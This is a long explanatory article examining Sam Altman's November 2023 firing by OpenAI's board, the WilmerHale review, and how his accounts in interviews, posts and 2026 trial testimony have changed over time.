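# What Sam Altman has said about being fired by OpenAI's board

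## The firing, the return and the official review

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's board of directors fired him as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. Altman has since talked about the firing often in interviews and in his own posts, and he spoke about it under oath in May 2026. The directors who fired him have given accounts that differ from his. In the months after the firing, a law firm investigated it for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings.

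### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 its leaders added a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise capital. Microsoft became the main outside backer and had pledged $13 billion by the time of the firing, according to Fortune (2023). In return, Microsoft received a minority stake in the for-profit arm but no seat on the nonprofit's board.

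OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to the mission and, unlike the board of an ordinary company, had no shareholders who could vote it out. In its statement on the firing, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said that the independent directors, who were a majority, held no equity in the company. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

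In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman. Greg Brockman, the company's president and a co-founder, chaired it. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and the chief scientist, was also a member. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to fire Altman. Brockman said afterwards that they had not involved him in the decision.

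Three more directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not filled their seats. That left six members, so four votes made a majority, whereas a board of nine would have needed five.

### Five days in November

The directors told Altman of his firing on a video call at about noon, California time, on the Friday. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix and had five to ten minutes' notice before the decision took effect. Sutskever told Brockman on a second call within half an hour, and the public announcement soon followed. Microsoft had little warning.

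People have argued about the wording of that announcement ever since. The board wrote that "a deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It added that it no longer had confidence in him as leader. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote more bluntly that the company had pushed him out. The directors did not say which incidents or subjects they meant, so staff, investors and reporters had to guess. An internal memo that Axios obtained narrowed the possibilities a little by ruling out "malfeasance".

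Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board wanted Brockman to give up the chair and keep his job. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers left with him.

By Saturday the two sides were discussing Altman's return. Altman has said that directors called him that morning to ask if he would talk. Press reports from that weekend also describe a campaign by investors, including Microsoft, to bring him back, so it is unclear whose initiative mattered most. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but then let a deadline pass without doing so. All sides accept that they negotiated over the weekend and did not reach a deal.

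On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to continue the talks, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the shake-up, Murati championed their return while she was interim chief executive. The board replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. A text exchange from these days surfaced in 2026 at the federal trial in Oakland of a suit against Altman, OpenAI and others by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who later fell out with its leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that when Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

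Shear was an awkward choice for the directors. When he took the job, he wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He then threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

Close to midnight in California that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team inside Microsoft, so some chronologies date the offer to Monday. The offer gave OpenAI's staff a place to work if they left. In a message to the company that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for having been "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return had failed.

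On Monday 20 November almost the whole staff signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors did. Two days later, Fortune put the number of signers at 700. The final count is usually given as 745 of 770 employees, or about 97 per cent. Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to fire Altman, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

People agree on the number of signatures but disagree about what they meant. Altman's supporters took them as a judgment on the board. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not back Altman. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They may have had more than one of these motives, and we can't tell them apart by counting signatures. The signatures do show that the board's legal power had little practical force by Monday, because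 the directors could choose who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone stay and work there.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive under a new three-person board: Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at this stage, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Shear called the outcome "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved." OpenAI formally confirmed the deal on 29 November and said Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board (Fortune, 2023).

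### The WilmerHale review

The investigation was one of the few things the departing directors got out of the deal. Ronan Farrow, who reported on Altman for The New Yorker, has said that they demanded it as a condition of leaving. The new board took control of it, and Taylor and Summers formed a special committee. They interviewed several law firms and announced on 8 December 2023 that they had picked two lawyers from WilmerHale. Both men owed their seats to the agreement that restored Altman, so they had a stake in the settlement being judged, though that does not make the review unsound.

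OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had examined the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and the termination of Altman as chief executive. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens of interviews" (OpenAI gave no exact figure) with members of the old board, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. According to the committee's summary, WilmerHale found that:

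- A "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman brought about the firing.
- Worries about product safety or security did not drive the decision. Nor did the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors thought that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
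- They acted on a shortened timetable. They gave key stakeholders no advance notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns.
- The public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales".
- The directors acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

On the committee's recommendation, the board endorsed the decision to rehire both men and declared its full confidence in them. Altman rejoined the board, which added three new directors. OpenAI also announced governance changes, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

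The review's findings about process criticize the old board. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, led with these findings, under a headline in which the review "rips" the loss of trust. Taylor was gentler when he spoke to reporters. *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (OODA Loop, 2024) quotes him as saying that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", a phrase missing from the published summary. He also described the breakdown in trust as between the board and "Sam and Greg", while the summary describes it as between the board and Altman alone.

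None of WilmerHale's findings settles whether the board was right to fire Altman. WilmerHale found that the November statement accurately described the board's "decision and rationales", meaning that the directors fired Altman for the reason they gave. The summary has no finding on whether they were right about him. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and a board with broad discretion does not need to show that it had no other choice.

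The board's claim of a "deliberative review process" is also somewhat at odds with WilmerHale's finding that it acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry. Perhaps the directors deliberated at length among themselves and then acted quickly without hearing the other side, but this isn't clear from the summary.

WilmerHale looked at management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and at others that its own lawyers identified, but the summary does not name any of them. It does not describe any instance in which Altman did or did not mislead a director, or explain what caused the loss of trust. Altman may be among the "members of OpenAI's prior Board" who were interviewed, since he was one, but the committee did not say so. It also did not say how the lawyers weighed contradictory accounts from witnesses. The summary is therefore no help in checking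 most specific claims by Altman or the former directors.

### What has come out since

Very little of the review has become public since March 2024, and it is not clear that a full report exists. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report which OpenAI chose not to publish, and PYMNTS, citing Reuters in early 2026, wrote that the company "has not made the report public". But in an April 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said he had confirmed that those involved "kept it out of writing" and relied on oral briefings, so that only an 800-word press release emerged. He contrasted this with WilmerHale's inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. The New Yorker reported that many employees and executives had expected a written report. It also reported that Altman recalled incoming directors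 receiving oral briefings on the investigation, and that a person involved disputed this.

The Musk trial might have made more about the firing public. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk's lawyers documents about the firing. But Musk himself then asked the court to keep the WilmerHale review from the jury. He argued that OpenAI meant to present a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the inquiry behind it, and that jurors might defer to a famous law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves.

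Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated 25 March, she allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing. She barred defence witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because testing that claim would need "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". In practice the ruling excluded the review, which is how *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported it.

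The judge also saw no basis for admitting the five exhibits attached to Musk's motion: the board resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None of them is a WilmerHale report, which fits Farrow's account but is weak evidence for it, since OpenAI could have withheld such a document as a privileged communication with its lawyers.

So the jurors heard about the firing from people involved in it, including Toner, McCauley and Altman, but did not hear WilmerHale's conclusions about it. They sided with OpenAI. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims concerned OpenAI's shift from charity to profit, and the court did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his board.

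## What Altman has said in interviews

Altman first spoke to the press about the firing on 29 November 2023, the day OpenAI formally confirmed his return and two and a half years before he testified about it. He has discussed it many times since. His account of the five days has hardly changed, but he has gradually said more about why he was fired. In 2023 he gave no reason, but by January 2025 he was talking about directors he had tried to remove.

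### The first interviews

The Verge interviewed Altman and Murati together and began by asking why the board had fired him. Altman repeatedly declined to answer. In the extract that OODA Loop published, he welcomed the new board's independent review and said he had little to add but was "looking forward to learning more". PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* was more critical of him, but also noted a hint of big changes to the nonprofit board.

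Altman had good reason to keep quiet, because he had just accepted an investigation into his own conduct and anything he told a reporter could have become evidence in it. But his wish to learn more implied that he did not know why the directors had acted, rather than that he knew and was declining to say.

Eight days later, Altman told Trevor Noah, the comedian and former host of The Daily Show, more about the firing, mostly how it had felt. The Los Angeles Times' *Sam Altman tells Trevor Noah what he really thinks about his ouster* (2023) described their 75-minute conversation as amiable. Altman said he had taken the directors' call in his hotel room with "no idea what it was gonna be". He then received so many messages that his phone's messaging app stopped working. He flew back to California thinking about what to work on next, not about returning to OpenAI. He had "really complicated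 feelings" about the directors approaching him on Saturday morning, but found that he wanted to go back.

Altman told Noah that the firing felt "super unfair", citing "the way it was handled". WilmerHale later found that the directors had not let him answer their concerns, which gives his complaint some support. But he was complaining about procedure and did not deny what the directors had accused him of. Mollman (2023), in *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him*, quotes him as "still a little bit in shock", but he was already calling the experience a "blessing in disguise" that had made him more empathetic. After Noah pointed out that AI might cost many people their jobs, Altman said that he had been unable to sleep early on the Saturday and had written himself a note about what he could learn for the day when other people blamed him as he was blaming the board.

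Fortune (2024) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman called the episode "wild", said it had caught him "off guard" and wanted to stop talking about it. He did remark on the loyalty of those who had stood by him, which he thought "quite unusual". He was also reminded that in 2023, when people asked why they should trust him with so much power, he had said the board could fire him. His return to OpenAI had cast doubt on whether it could, and he gave his fullest answer two months later.

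### What he thinks was wrong with the old board

The podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Altman in March 2024, just after OpenAI had announced the result of the WilmerHale review, and they spent most of the first 24 minutes on the firing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman calls the firing "the most painful professional experience of my life" and "chaotic and shameful and upsetting". He says he drifted through the days in a "fugue state" for a month or more afterwards. He wanted to "crawl into a cave and recover", but he had a company to run.

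He gave Fridman a fuller account of the weekend than he had given Noah. On Friday afternoon he got few answers, but he thought the board was entitled to fire him. After brief "confusion and rage", he began planning a small AGI research effort, because working with researchers was what he had always liked most about the job. That evening OpenAI's executives told him they would fight the decision. On Saturday two directors called, said they had not meant to destabilise things, and asked if they could talk about his return. He did not want to at first, but then he thought about the staff, partners and shareholders, and told the directors "here's the stuff I would need". Until Sunday evening he kept hearing that a deal was almost done. The board then appointed Shear instead, and Altman called that moment "the low point of the whole thing".

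Altman told Fridman that, except on Sunday night, the dominant emotion of the weekend was "love, not hate". Colleagues and people he hadn't spoken to in a decade were sending him kind messages, and he compared reading them to hearing his own eulogy.

Fridman asked how rigorous the board's deliberations had been, or whether a few conversations had escalated. Altman didn't say, but he called the directors "well-meaning people on the whole" and said that people who feel time pressure make "suboptimal decisions". He was generous about their motives, but he took for granted that the decision was a mistake and left out what they said he had done. In this part of the conversation, Fridman did not ask what the board had meant by "not consistently candid", and Altman did not bring it up.

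Altman was much more forthcoming about the board as an institution. He said most boards answer to shareholders, but the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" unless someone writes extra rules. He thought OpenAI should perhaps have considered this more carefully. He would like its board to answer "to the world as a whole", as far as practical, but did not say how it could.

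He also thought that too few of the old directors had much board experience. The board had shrunk from nine members to six in about a year, and then, he said, "we couldn't agree on who to add". Altman sat on that board himself, so he bears some of the responsibility for the empty seats. In another interview, late in 2024, he said that the firing would not have happened if even one of the three directors who left in 2023 had stayed. Four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven, so presumably he thinks a seventh director would have talked the others out of it.

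None of this is much evidence about whether the directors were right about Altman. A larger and more experienced board might have followed a better process, giving him notice and a hearing, and still lost confidence in him.

Altman also said he did not think he could work with the old board "in the same configuration", although he was grateful that D'Angelo stayed. He said the old directors suggested Summers. He believed he had proposed Taylor even before that weekend, but Taylor had been too busy. By Altman's account, then, each side proposed one of the two men who went on to oversee the WilmerHale review, which makes the committee look a little less like his own creation. He admitted that there had been no time for a rigorous selection: "You do that on the battlefield." He said OpenAI was now choosing directors in groups to get a mix of nonprofit, business, legal and governance expertise.

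Fridman also asked about Sutskever. Altman said he loved Sutskever and hoped they would work together for the rest of his career, but would not speak for him about his plans or public silence. He dismissed a popular rumour that Sutskever had acted after seeing a secret breakthrough, saying, "None of us have seen AGI." Sutskever left OpenAI two months after the interview.

Altman said the firing had made him less trusting. He had always lived with his guard down and accepted that he would occasionally get "a little bit screwed" for it. Now he was planning for bad scenarios, and he disliked the change. He acknowledged that people could make "all kinds of comments" about how far he should have trusted the directors or what he should have done differently, but he made none himself. He then said he thought he deserved "a very good grade" for the staff he had hired.

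More than an hour later, Fridman asked Altman if he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman answered that no one person should have total control over OpenAI or AGI, then brought up his firing as a difficulty for that position. He said he did not fight it at first, because it was "the will of the board", but later "clearly did fight it". He said he could defend the specifics, but did not go into them. The board had "the legal ability" to fire him, he said, but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He said it had become harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board can just fire him.

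This was a real concession that the board was too weak to make a dismissal stick, whereas earlier in the same conversation he had described the problem as a board with a lot of power that answered to nobody. Both can be true, but they call for different remedies. Making directors answer to more people would not help them dismiss a chief executive whose staff will leave with him. Altman said that he did not want super-voting control of the company and that governments needed to set rules for all AI companies, which may be sensible but would not solve this problem.

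At the AI for Good conference on 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, asked Altman about a podcast in which Toner, a former OpenAI director, had accused him of withholding information and "outright lying". Altman replied, "I disagree with her recollection of events" (AccessWDUN, 2024), but did not give his own. He added that Toner "genuinely cares about a good AGI outcome" and that he wished her well.

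### A demand he regrets and an admission

Altman was far angrier in January 2025, when Bloomberg Businessweek published a long interview by its former editor Josh Tyrangiel. In a newsletter about the interview, Tyrangiel said he was surprised by how eager Altman was to discuss the firing, and that a year later Altman was still "really pissed" and didn't try to hide it (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2025). *OpenAI #10*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes much of what Altman said and disputes parts of it.

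Altman now explained what he had meant by "the stuff I would need." When the two directors called on Saturday, he was "supermad" and refused, then said he would return only "if the whole board quits." The demand had felt just to him, but he now wished he had "taken a different tack." In the other interview from late 2024, he guessed that a milder reply would have settled the matter that same morning. This account differs from the one he gave Fridman, in which the board's delays prolonged the weekend. Here the first obstacle was his own demand that the directors resign. Altman and the board then argued over who should replace them, and each side found some of the other's ideas "ridiculous."

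Tyrangiel also asked what the board had meant by its complaint about candour. Altman answered that people had characterised several matters unfairly. One was the launch of ChatGPT, of which he had "a different memory and interpretation" from the directors who say he did not tell them about it. He conceded that he had not told them it would be a huge deal. He added that he had had "issues with various board members" over what he saw as conflicts or other problematic behaviour, and that they had disliked the way he "tried to get them off the board". "Lesson learned on that," he said.

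This was more than he had told Fridman about the cause, and it concerned more than one director. But he admitted fault only in his manner. He did not say what he had done that they objected to, or what the lesson was. He did not accept that he had misled anybody, and he denied having been "sneaky". The most he would grant was that "the board did not understand the full picture", which he blamed on how fast OpenAI was moving. That is an awkward defence, because a board depends largely on its chief executive for the full picture, and the directors' complaint was that they could not do their job with what he told them.

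Altman spoke with some warmth about the directors' sincerity. During the crisis, one of them had told staff that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission, a remark many people mocked. Altman said this was what "courage of convictions actually looks like". He said he disagreed with all of the old board's conclusions but respected its "misplaced but genuine conviction" about AGI going wrong. He added that the directors had perhaps thought that AGI was close and that OpenAI was not being responsible with it.

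The compliment attributes the firing to the directors' fear of AGI, an explanation that neither WilmerHale's findings nor Shear's statement at the time supports. Readers who accept it can admire the directors and disagree with them without asking whether Altman was honest with them.

Altman respected the former board members but complained about the problems they had left him. Investigations followed, and he accused an unnamed former board member of "leaking fake news to the press", without saying which stories were false. In stronger language, he said that the people who had wronged him and the company were gone and "now I had to clean up their mess". He described walking through his house alone on dark December evenings, depressed and tired. He had earlier described the same weeks to Fridman as something close to illness, without blaming anyone.

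Altman may have been just as angry in the March 2024 interview as in the January 2025 one and had more reason to hide it. In March 2024 Sutskever still worked at OpenAI, and Altman hoped to keep him. By January 2025 all three directors who had lost their seats were outside the company, and Toner had publicly accused Altman of lying.

### The charge of deception

Altman describes Sunday night as the worst moment in both interviews, but he accuses the directors of dishonesty only in the second. He told Tyrangiel that all through Saturday and Sunday, the directors said the deal was almost done and they were waiting only for legal advice while lawyers drafted the board's consents. He asked if they were telling him the truth, and they assured him, "You're coming back." Then they announced Shear, which Altman called "real deception".

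Mowshowitz objects that Altman left out his own ultimatums. By Mowshowitz's account, Altman repeatedly gave the board public deadlines, demanded that every director resign, and let it be known that refusal would destroy OpenAI. The directors could not meet those terms in time and faced the collapse of the company, so they made Shear temporary chief executive. Shear was very willing to help bring Altman back and stepped aside within days. Mowshowitz argues that the directors had not deceived Altman, because they still intended to reinstate him. He adds that he might have believed Altman if Altman had blamed the public threats on allies acting alone, but Altman did not mention the threats in this interview.

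There is good support for this. Press reports from the weekend describe a deadline that the directors let pass, and Altman's account, in which he tells the board "You have all the power", is hard to reconcile with the support he was gaining from the company's staff and main investor. Altman has also given another innocent reason for the appointment. He said in late 2024 that Murati had told the directors she would resign as interim chief executive, so they needed somebody else.

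But the objection explains why the directors wanted Shear and doesn't fully answer Altman's charge, which is about what they told him on Sunday while they were arranging Shear's appointment. If they were still saying that he was coming back that day, they misled him, even if they hoped to reinstate him later in the week. Fortune (2025) cites a 2024 interview in which Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, similarly said that the board had led Altman to believe he would return before Shear took over. Chesky is a close ally who helped broker the talks, and he may well have heard this from Altman. Whether the board misled Altman depends on what was said in a few phone calls, and in these interviews only Altman's side describes them.

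### Who was asking

Tyrangiel said on Bloomberg's podcast (2025) that OpenAI invited him to San Francisco for the Businessweek interview because it had things it wanted to "straighten out for the record". He put his own theory to Altman, that the directors were purists about the nonprofit and Altman would not let the company die for their principles. This theory is close to Altman's own account, and it makes candour a side issue. Tyrangiel called it a hunch that he could not confirm without getting all the parties in front of microphones.

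Tyrangiel also noticed how carefully Altman fits his words to his listeners. Altman had asked who the audience was before filming an earlier television special with Oprah Winfrey, and Tyrangiel wrote in the Bloomberg Businessweek newsletter that he "recalibrated" for Bloomberg's readers. Tyrangiel meant this as praise, but it is also a reason not to read too much into the difference between Altman's forgiving tone on the Lex Fridman Podcast and his fury ten months later, since he may have judged that each suited its audience. Readers can see from Fridman's long transcript which questions he never asked, but for the edited magazine interview they have to rely on Tyrangiel's statement that he cut very little.

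I would put most weight on the points Altman conceded without needing to, such as the demand that the whole board quit.

For an April 2026 New Yorker article, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed Altman and people on the other side of the dispute, and asked him about what those people had said. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the article's account of a tense call after the firing, in which the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him saying repeatedly that this was "just so fucked up", and then, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine that he did not recall the exchange. If those people remember correctly, the directors did tell him their general complaint during the crisis, and the answers he says he could not get were the specifics.

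## What Altman has written, and what he said under oath

Altman's posts and messages about the firing are milder than his interviews, where he could be asked follow-up questions. In some of his writing he came closer to apologizing than he did in any interview, but only for how he had behaved in a dispute, never for misleading anyone. In May 2026, Musk's lawyer confronted him with the accusation of dishonesty in front of a jury, and Altman rejected it.

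### Messages in 2023 and 2024

Altman first commented publicly on his return in a short post on X on 22 November 2023. He said he was looking forward to coming back and mentioned the new board and Nadella's support, according to DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023).

The message to staff that OpenAI published a week later is nearly all thanks. Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and felt "zero ill will towards him". He thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working with him on a solution, and said he was "sincerely thankful" to the two who were leaving for their effort. He credited Shear with a "key and constructive role". He gave the staff "top marks" for their judgment under stress, and noted that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

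Altman did not write in the message that the board had fired him, or mention its reason. He called the episode an "unclear and unprecedented situation" and gave no hint that he might have contributed to it. That is unsurprising, since he was trying to calm the company and had just agreed to an investigation. The message is also a poor guide to what he felt, given how angrily he spoke about the same people to Bloomberg a year later.

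Altman thanked Hurd, Chesky, Taylor and Summers, writing that they had "put their lives on hold" to support the mission. Taylor and Summers were about to oversee the inquiry into his conduct. He may have meant only that those two had agreed to join the board during a crisis, but he was thanking them as people who had helped.

Around the same time, Altman (2023) defended D'Angelo on X, though D'Angelo had just voted to fire him for a lack of candour. People had asked whether D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, since he also ran Quora and its chatbot service, Poe. Altman replied that D'Angelo had always been "very clear with me and the Board" about the potential conflict, and had offered to leave if the others ever thought it necessary.

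In March 2024, when OpenAI announced the result of the WilmerHale review, Altman posted an apology for how he had dealt with a former director, whom he had believed to be harming the company. He did not name the director or withdraw his complaint, but the apology made public that he had been in conflict with someone whose job was to supervise him. Ten months passed before he told Bloomberg that he had tried to get directors off the board.

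### "Reflections"

Altman (2025) published "Reflections" on his blog on 5 January, the same day as the Bloomberg Businessweek interview, and thanked Tyrangiel for "sort of prompting this". He had not written about the firing on the blog before. The closest was a December 2023 list of 17 pieces of advice, which included "Get back up and keep going" but did not mention the board. Most of "Reflections" is about the growth of ChatGPT and OpenAI's plans to build AGI and then superintelligence. The firing takes up five paragraphs in the middle.

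Altman introduces his firing with a joke that on any given Friday seven things may go badly wrong by 1 pm. On one particular Friday, he says, the main one was that he "got fired by surprise on a video call". The board published a blog post about it right after they hung up. It felt to him "like a dream gone wrong". He found the "fog of war" the strangest part of the days that followed, when "none of us" could get "satisfactory answers about what had happened, or why".

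The board's blog post did give an answer, though with so little detail that Altman could fairly call it unsatisfactory. "Reflections" omits that answer, so someone who learned of the firing only from Altman's essay would not know that the directors had accused him of anything.

He then calls the whole event "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He writes that he wishes he had "done things differently" but does not name any of those things, so it is unclear what he is admitting. Altman was a director as well as the chief executive, so he may mean that he helped to leave the board small and inexperienced. Or he may mean how he treated some of its members, or how he fought to come back. A failure of governance is also shared by a group, whereas the directors complained that one person had not been candid with the rest.

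Altman is more definite about what he learned, which is the importance of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience". That lesson is mostly about other people, and Fast Company Middle East similarly read the passage as Altman taking responsibility while implying that the old board lacked the perspective to govern a company like OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought the statement was about as good as anyone could expect from Altman, but strongly disagreed with his claim that OpenAI had come out of the crisis with stronger governance.

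Earlier in the essay, Altman comes closer to giving a cause. He writes that building a company very fast, with little training, is a messy process in which "conflicts and misunderstanding abound". He is describing OpenAI in general and does not apply this to the board. But he told Bloomberg much the same thing, blaming the company's speed for the directors not seeing the full picture, and he later talked about misunderstandings again in court.

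The essay and the interview differ most in what Altman holds against the directors. He told Tyrangiel that they had deceived him. In "Reflections" he accuses nobody, names no director and describes no dispute from before the firing. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because he could sincerely believe both that the directors meant well and that they misled him over one weekend. But he had time to edit "Reflections", and he left out his grievances. He also left out the attempts to remove directors, which would have helped readers see why the board might have wanted him gone.

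In a footnote at the end, longer than the passage about the firing, Altman thanks Chesky and Ron Conway, a veteran startup investor. He is "reasonably confident" that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them. He says they worked around the clock for days, used their "vast networks for everything needed", and stopped him from making several mistakes, which he doesn't identify.

This is warm and probably heartfelt, and it also bears on his claim that the directors held all the power that weekend. The footnote describes two of the best-connected people in Silicon Valley working full time on his side, so the directors were clearly up against more than Altman alone. It doesn't show that the two made threats on his behalf, as Mowshowitz suspects somebody did.

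### The post of April 2026

Altman conceded more after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house at 3:45 am on Friday 10 April 2026. It bounced off and hurt nobody. That afternoon he posted a photo of his family, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He then turned to Farrow and Marantz's profile of him, published a few days before, which he called an "incendiary article", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported. He wrote that someone had suggested to him that the article made things more dangerous for him, and that he had brushed this aside but was now "awake in the middle of the night and pissed".

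In the same post he listed things he was not proud of. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quotes two that concern the firing. One was "being conflict averse", which he said had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI" (quoted in The Decoder). The other was "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which he said had led to "a huge mess for the company". He called himself a flawed person and said he had made many other mistakes. Kotova's *The ring of power pushes insanity* adds that he apologised to people he may have offended.

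Fifteen months after complaining to Bloomberg about having to clean up "their mess", he connected the mess with his own behaviour. He did not quite say that he caused it, because his sentence can also mean that the conflict led to the mess, whoever was to blame for the conflict. Still, it is the plainest admission he has made in writing. The 2024 apology concerned one director, and in "Reflections" he had attributed the failure to everyone involved, including himself. Here he criticised his own conduct towards the board as a whole.

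Altman's admission that he is averse to conflict is odd given that, by his own account, he had tried to push directors out. It makes more sense if he tried to do so indirectly, to avoid arguing with the people involved. Someone who dislikes conflict may also tell each colleague what that colleague wants to hear, and colleagues who compare notes may well call that lying. Altman did not make this connection. If he had, he and the directors would have been describing much the same behaviour and disagreeing mainly about whether it was dishonest.

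It is hard to know how much the circumstances shaped the post. Altman wrote it within hours of an attack on his home, when he was angry and short of sleep, so it was probably less rehearsed than "Reflections". But he also had reason to confess to something milder than dishonesty, because he was answering an article in which former colleagues called him a liar, and the Musk trial was less than three weeks away.

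### Testimony at the Musk trial

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a business, with Microsoft's help. He wanted the court to undo the conversion, return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit arm and remove both men from their positions.

Musk's lawyers used the firing to argue that nobody should believe Altman and that the nonprofit board did not really control the company.

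Altman testified on Tuesday 12 May. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned him first and, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), focused on Musk's efforts to get control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then cross-examined him and spent much of the time on Altman's honesty. Press reports do not always make clear which lawyer Altman was answering.

*Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) has the fullest quotations about the firing. Altman said he had poured years of his life into OpenAI and was watching it "about to be destroyed". He was "very angry and hurt and upset", and the firing "felt like an incredible betrayal". He said he could have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft, but he went back to OpenAI because he cared about the mission and the people.

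He also denied the accusation more directly than he had before. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, adding that he had only been trying to "make safe AI and distribute it to humanity". He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", but that "was never my intent".

Altman was denying intent, which the board's statement did not mention. An executive can leave a board badly informed through haste or a dislike of awkward conversations, without meaning to deceive it. So Altman could have been telling the truth in court and the directors could still have been right to complain. By speaking of misunderstandings, he accepted that somebody had been mistaken about something, but in the press accounts he does not say who or about what.

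Molo kept returning to the phrase "consistently candid". According to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), Altman said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that "they asked me to come back the next morning". The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

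His point about the next morning has some force, since it would be odd for directors who thought their chief executive was a habitual liar to want him back within a day. But by Saturday executives and investors were in revolt, and the directors could have reopened talks to save the company without changing their minds about him. WilmerHale's finding that the November statement accurately gave the board's reasons is also evidence against his doubts, though the jury did not hear about it.

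Molo began his questions about honesty in general by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his answer as "I believe so", while The Mendocino Voice has "I think so". Altman said the jury should believe him. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said that he typically did but had told the occasional lie. He agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar, but described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo also asked whether he told people things "because you believe that's what they want to hear", whether or not they were true. One might expect similar behaviour from the conflict aversion Altman had admitted to a month before.

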